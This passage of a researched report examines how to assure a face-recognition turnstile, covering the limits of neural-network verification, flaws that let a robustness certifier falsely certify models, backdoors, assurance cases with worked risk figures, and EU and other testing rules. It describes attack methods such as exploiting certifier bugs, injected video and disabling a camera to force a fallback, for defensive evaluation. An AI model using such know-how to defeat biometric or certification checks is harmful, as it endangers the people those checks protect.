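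The methods also cover only the network. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises VNN-COMP's tools for analysing how a network's outputs depend on its inputs in isolation from the rest of the system. A printed pattern reaches the network through cloth, light, a lens and video compression, so it is hard to calculate which pixel values the network could receive. An attacker who injects a false video can replace every pixel, so a proof limited to small changes does not cover that attack. A proof about single frames also leaves out the tracker and the alarm rule.

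### When the certifier is wrong

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in an earlier certifier. It was designed to check a network's outputs cheaply with a single number L, the most that the gap between two output scores can change for each unit of distance that the input moves:

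```
certified if:  (top score − any other score) > ε × L
```

If the top two scores are 9 and 4 and L is 10, the answer is certified for ε = 0.3, because the gap of 5 can shrink by at most 3. It is not certified for ε = 0.6, because the bound allows the gap to shrink by 6. The method is valid only if L is not underestimated.

One flaw made the computed L far too small for networks with very small parameters. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the parameters in one layer while doubling those in the next, which should leave the true value of L practically unchanged. The certifier then rated 98.42% of 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but the researchers found changes within that distance that fooled the network on 8,682 of those certified digits. A dishonest vendor could use the same method to sell a fragile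 model with an excellent certificate.

A second flaw made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the value of ε. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could search for an input that produced such an output. The third flaw was that rounding errors reduced L to zero for networks with extremely small parameters. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two, which were programming mistakes, to the developers.

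They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions and approaches L from above, whereas the earlier program approached it from below and could stop too soon. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the new certifier passed 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one, so the extra assurance barely reduced its usefulness. Known attacks show that the highest possible figure is only 1.72 percentage points above the new certifier's result.

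However, the certifier handles only simple networks, which are fully connected, use ReLU and have no bias terms (constants that each neuron adds to its inputs). On small colour photographs, the network it certified was 57.7% accurate, and at ε = 0.141 only 36% of images were both correctly classified and certified. Tobler and colleagues also assumed some standard mathematical facts rather than proving them in Dafny. Their proof applies to a network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas one installed in a turnstile rounds every result, and they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

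False proofs are also hard to catch in the competition. A tool that reports a counterexample has to produce it, but a tool that reports a proof normally loses points only if someone else finds a valid counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 claims, while the overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with counterexamples, so little could expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks. ACT may still have a better method for that kind of network.

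SoundnessBench tests for this problem using claims with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On its 60 claims, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. Vibecheck, the competition's overall runner-up, received no penalties there or elsewhere in the main track. A language model had written most of its code over two months. For the claims Vibecheck reported as proved, the lack of penalties shows only that nobody found a counterexample. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

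Rounding can even make two contradictory answers look correct. In earlier competitions, a counterexample counted even if it exceeded the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a claim that another refuted. The organisers now require the input to stay exactly within the limits, and they run the network on a fixed version of one program. Results very close to a threshold can still depend on that program. The turnstile vendor should verify the compressed network it installs. To allow for rounding differences, it could aim to prove that Ana's score stays above 0.61 rather than 0.60.

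### What can a narrow proof exclude?

Despite these gaps, even a narrow proof can rule out every attack within a defined set, which no number of tests can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verification as the only technique in its review that can establish whether any input in a declared set would change a network's output. After 900 failed attacks in testing, an attacker can still succeed with a method that the laboratory left out. But if a verifier has soundly proved that the system will refuse the stranger under every change of up to one brightness step, an attacker limited to such changes will fail, even if he knows every parameter.

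A proof from a sound verifier also rules out backdoors triggered by tiny changes to the stranger's image within the limit, because any such trigger would be a counterexample. For the simple networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result, however, the verifier must often run out of time even on honest models. An efficient verifier that routinely proved such claims for honest models could distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the result rules out. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, but a successful one still excludes a backdoor around that image.

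Checking each decision as it happens would also reduce the problem that proofs cover only chosen images. Tobler and colleagues' program calculates L once, in minutes or hours, and then checks each output in about eight milliseconds. If somebody extended it to face matchers, a turnstile could send uncertified matches to a guard. The check would still miss a silicone mask, which changes the image far more than the limit allows, and it might send the guard so many genuine employees that the site would switch it off.

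Proofs are much more complete for components with few inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, so the claims can cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of just inputs close to one example. Three tools settled all 186 claims, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

The office site also has simple components like this, though most are ordinary software. An engineer could prove that the guard always receives an alert after three detections in a row, for every possible sequence of frames, or that the turnstile never treats text from a QR code as a database command. The second proof would have ruled out the flaw that opened the ZKTeco terminal's door, and it doesn't require defining a face.

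## How does test evidence support a decision to deploy?

An employer deciding whether to install the turnstile may have a false match rate, results from a mask test and a few weeks of fuzzing, and a proof about one piece of software. An assurance case combines such results in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. The author states one main claim, divides it into sub-claims, gives the evidence for each and lists the remaining doubts. Engineers have written such arguments for aircraft, railways and oil platforms for decades, usually calling them "safety cases".

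### A small case for the turnstile

Suppose the main claim is that a stranger with a found badge gets past the entrance in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The claim applies to the main entrance on working days, with a guard at the desk, one firmware version, the installed camera and lamp, and a match threshold of 0.60. It excludes silicone masks, employees who help the stranger, and people who climb over the gate. The results in the table are invented.

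| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests mainly on | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The matcher rarely accepts an undisguised stranger | 200 false matches in 100,000 comparisons | Statistics | Test faces may differ from the staff's; close relatives |
| Sensor | Photographs, screens and paper masks fail | 150 attempts with each kind, using 15 copies; none succeeded | Statistics | Other fakes; sunlight in the lobby |
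| Software | No outsider can open the gate or change the staff list | Proof about QR-code text; three weeks of fuzzing; two-week red-team exercise | Proof for one part, judgement for the rest | Flaws that cause no crash |
| Operators | The guard does not admit strangers whom the turnstile refuses | 20 rehearsals without a mistake | Statistics, from a small sample | Guards may have guessed it was a test |

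The proof covers every possible QR code, but somebody still has to judge whether the software the engineer analysed is the same as the software on the terminal. The statistical rows also depend on judgement, because a person chose the fakes and decided that the laboratory's lighting was close enough to the lobby's.

The model's result is comfortably good enough. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% upper limit on its false match rate is about 0.23%. The sensor's result is not. As with the 15 masks in a FIDO test, the upper limit for each kind of fake lies between 2.0% and 18.1%. For the guard, 20 rehearsals without a mistake give an upper limit of 13.9%, which matters more than it may seem, because a stranger whom the turnstile refuses can walk over to the desk and say that the machine is broken:

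```
chance of getting in = turnstile accepts + (turnstile refuses × guard then admits)
                     = 0.002 + (0.998 × 0.139)
                     ≈ 0.14
```

The evidence is therefore compatible with a stranger getting in on one attempt in seven, and a better matcher would hardly change that, so the case doesn't support its main claim. Showing that guards make this mistake less than once in 100 times would take about 300 rehearsals, and by then they would probably recognise the testers. It would be easier to change the procedure so that a refused person can enter only when their manager comes to fetch them.

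The employer could also make a weaker claim. Showing that each kind of fake works less than once in 100 attempts would take about 300 different copies of it, if presenting the same copy again adds no evidence. Showing that it works less than once in 20 attempts would take about 60 copies.

Doubts about the sub-claims can also add up. If the employer is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false ranges from 5%, if they are only ever false together, to 20%, if no two are ever false together.

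### Arguments written after the decision

A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, concluded that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that the work had become largely a paperwork exercise.

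The same could easily happen at the office. If the employer has already signed the contract and told half the guards they will lose their jobs, whoever writes the case will be under pressure to choose tests the turnstile can pass and to list the difficult fakes as exclusions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected more generally that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is.

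A written case doesn't prevent this, but it at least gives critics a specific claim and a list of exclusions to attack. It seems worth the small cost for the employer to write down before testing which results would stop the installation, and to pay somebody else to argue against the case.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a "high-risk" system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, usually the developer, must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, it also needs measures against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds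 it has set in advance.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limits. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in its provisions and a gap between its legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

For the turnstile and the fence camera, the vagueness probably doesn't matter, because neither seems to count as a high-risk biometric system. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives examples:

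| Use | High-risk as biometrics? |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for secure areas in a company's offices | No |
| Thermal cameras that detect people without identifying them | No |
| Face recognition at a stadium entrance, where people step up to the camera | No |
| Searching stadium CCTV afterwards to identify offenders | Yes |
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private CCTV image | Yes |

The examples appear to follow draft guidelines from May 2026. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says the guidelines are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for the authorities. A fence camera at a power station might still fall under a separate category, safety components of critical infrastructure.

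Even clearly high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification. The deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

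The Omnibus also clarifies that a vendor that lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other customers, this exemption gives vendors a reason to delay a major improvement, or to describe it as minor, while attackers improve their methods.

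Most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but under Article 43, providers of remote biometric identification may do so only if they have fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), three of these standards were out for public comment in May, including one on cybersecurity, and most of the others were still in preparation. Once the standards are finished, outside assessment will therefore become optional for many vendors.

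The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter more to the office site, because it covers connected products generally and specifically lists biometric readers. It requires manufacturers to test and review their products' security regularly, and most of its duties apply from December 2027 under the original timetable. A manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving flaws like those in the ZKTeco door terminal, even though the law doesn't prescribe fuzzing. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

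Neither act requires a surveillance system to be red-teamed before it is deployed. Article 55 of the AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Duties on identity checks and public buyers

TS 119 461, a specification from the European standards body ETSI (2025), requires that an accredited laboratory test a remote identity-checking service's defences against both presentation and injection attacks. The first test is due by the end of 2026, and testing must be repeated at least every two years. The injection test must be at Level 2 for baseline identity proofing and Level 3 for extended identity proofing.

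ETSI sets no maximum APCER because, it says, technology is improving too quickly. Each service publishes its own goal, which must be at least as good as industry best practice, and the service must meet it. Meeting the BPCER goal and detecting morphed photographs are only recommended.

A specification like this binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that companies need the extended level to issue credentials for the EU's digital identity wallets. In October, Biometric Update described trust service providers as racing to finish their tests. The rule doesn't apply to the turnstile, but an employer that enrols staff remotely could write the same requirement into the contract.

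In the US, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, under conditions that reflect real use. An agency without access to the model itself must test it another way, such as by sending queries and observing the outputs. Agencies can grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't bind private buyers or require a red team. Such duties are generally absent, but a 2005 law requires nuclear power plants to undergo mock attacks, which test guards and alarms together, at least every three years.

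UK public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that the force still had to meet its own duty. A public buyer therefore can't rely on a vendor's assurance alone. It also has to decide what to measure, and the testing researcher Neily Sanon, cited in Biometric Update, says that people in the field do not all agree on how to measure fairness in face recognition. Because the duty concerns discrimination, a force could meet it without testing the software against masks or adversarial patterns.

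### Standards for robustness and red-teaming

Two families of international standards cover AI testing more generally. One of them, ISO/IEC 24029, covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical. The second part, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a network is robust. Users decide which input changes the proof should cover, so a vendor could follow the standard carefully and still prove robustness only to changes that are irrelevant to the lobby.

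The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, published in 2025, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to them. A part on red-teaming was still in development at that time, so a buyer who wants a red-team exercise should specify the goal, the testers' access, the number of days and the contents of the report in the contract, rather than just cite a standard.

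### Who tests, and who sees the failures?

An outside team is not fully independent if the vendor chooses it, pays it and decides what to publish. For example, Biometric Update reported that Citadelo's attacks on Innovatrics' toolkit failed, but attributed that account to the two companies. A buyer with enough money can hire the team directly and have it send the report to the buyer and the vendor at the same time. Smaller buyers could share the cost, since many of them use the same product.

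Selective disclosure can make even an honest laboratory's results misleading. Suppose a product is so close to the limit that it passes a mask test half the time. If the vendor submits it to three laboratories, it has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.5^3), which it can announce while omitting any failures. The buyer should ask for a signed list of every outside test of the product in the past two years, including those that the vendor stopped early.

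The AI Act will require some disclosure. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes its provider, and the Omnibus requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The rule will usually not cover rebranded door terminals, where it would be useful, because they will usually not be high-risk.

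### Retesting after a change

Not every update makes all the old evidence worthless:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | Both error rates; success rates of fakes | Recalculate from saved scores, without new volunteers |
| Retrained or compressed model | All matcher results; any proof about the network | Start with images that fooled the old version |
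| Camera, lens or lamp | Tests with live people and physical fakes | Keep proofs about unchanged software |
| Firmware | Fuzzing and red-team results for the changed code | Keep matcher results if old and new versions give identical scores on saved images |
| Guards' procedure | Rehearsals | Keep the technical tests |

The savings depend on the laboratory keeping the scores. If it recorded only a pass, changing the threshold from 0.60 to 0.58 means inviting all the volunteers back. The contract should therefore require the laboratory to keep the scores, with suitable protection for the volunteers' data, and the vendor to announce every change in advance.

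Some changes happen without an update. Employees age, a lens gets dirty, or a new glass door lets in more light. If wrongful refusals rose from the usual ten a day to 30, the increase would be obvious from daily records within a day or two. A rise in false matches produces no complaints, because the people who benefit from them keep quiet. The employer can find false matches only by looking for them, for example by having volunteers from another office try borrowed badges every month.

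### Fallbacks

A second factor can compensate for some of the doubt about face recognition. Suppose a kind of fake face that testers didn't try works on 5% of attempts. If employees also need a random four-digit PIN and get three tries, a stranger guessing the PIN has a 0.03% chance. He would pass both checks about once in 67,000 attempts, provided that the checks are independent. If he has watched the employee type the PIN, his chance goes back to 5%.

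A fallback also gives attackers another way in. If the turnstile accepts badges alone whenever its camera fails, anyone who can disable the camera can bypass the face check. Keeping the gate shut is more secure, but it could leave hundreds of employees in the lobby on a Monday morning, and the guard might wave them all through. In either case, the building must still let people out in a fire. Rehearsals and red-team exercises should therefore include a morning with the camera switched off.
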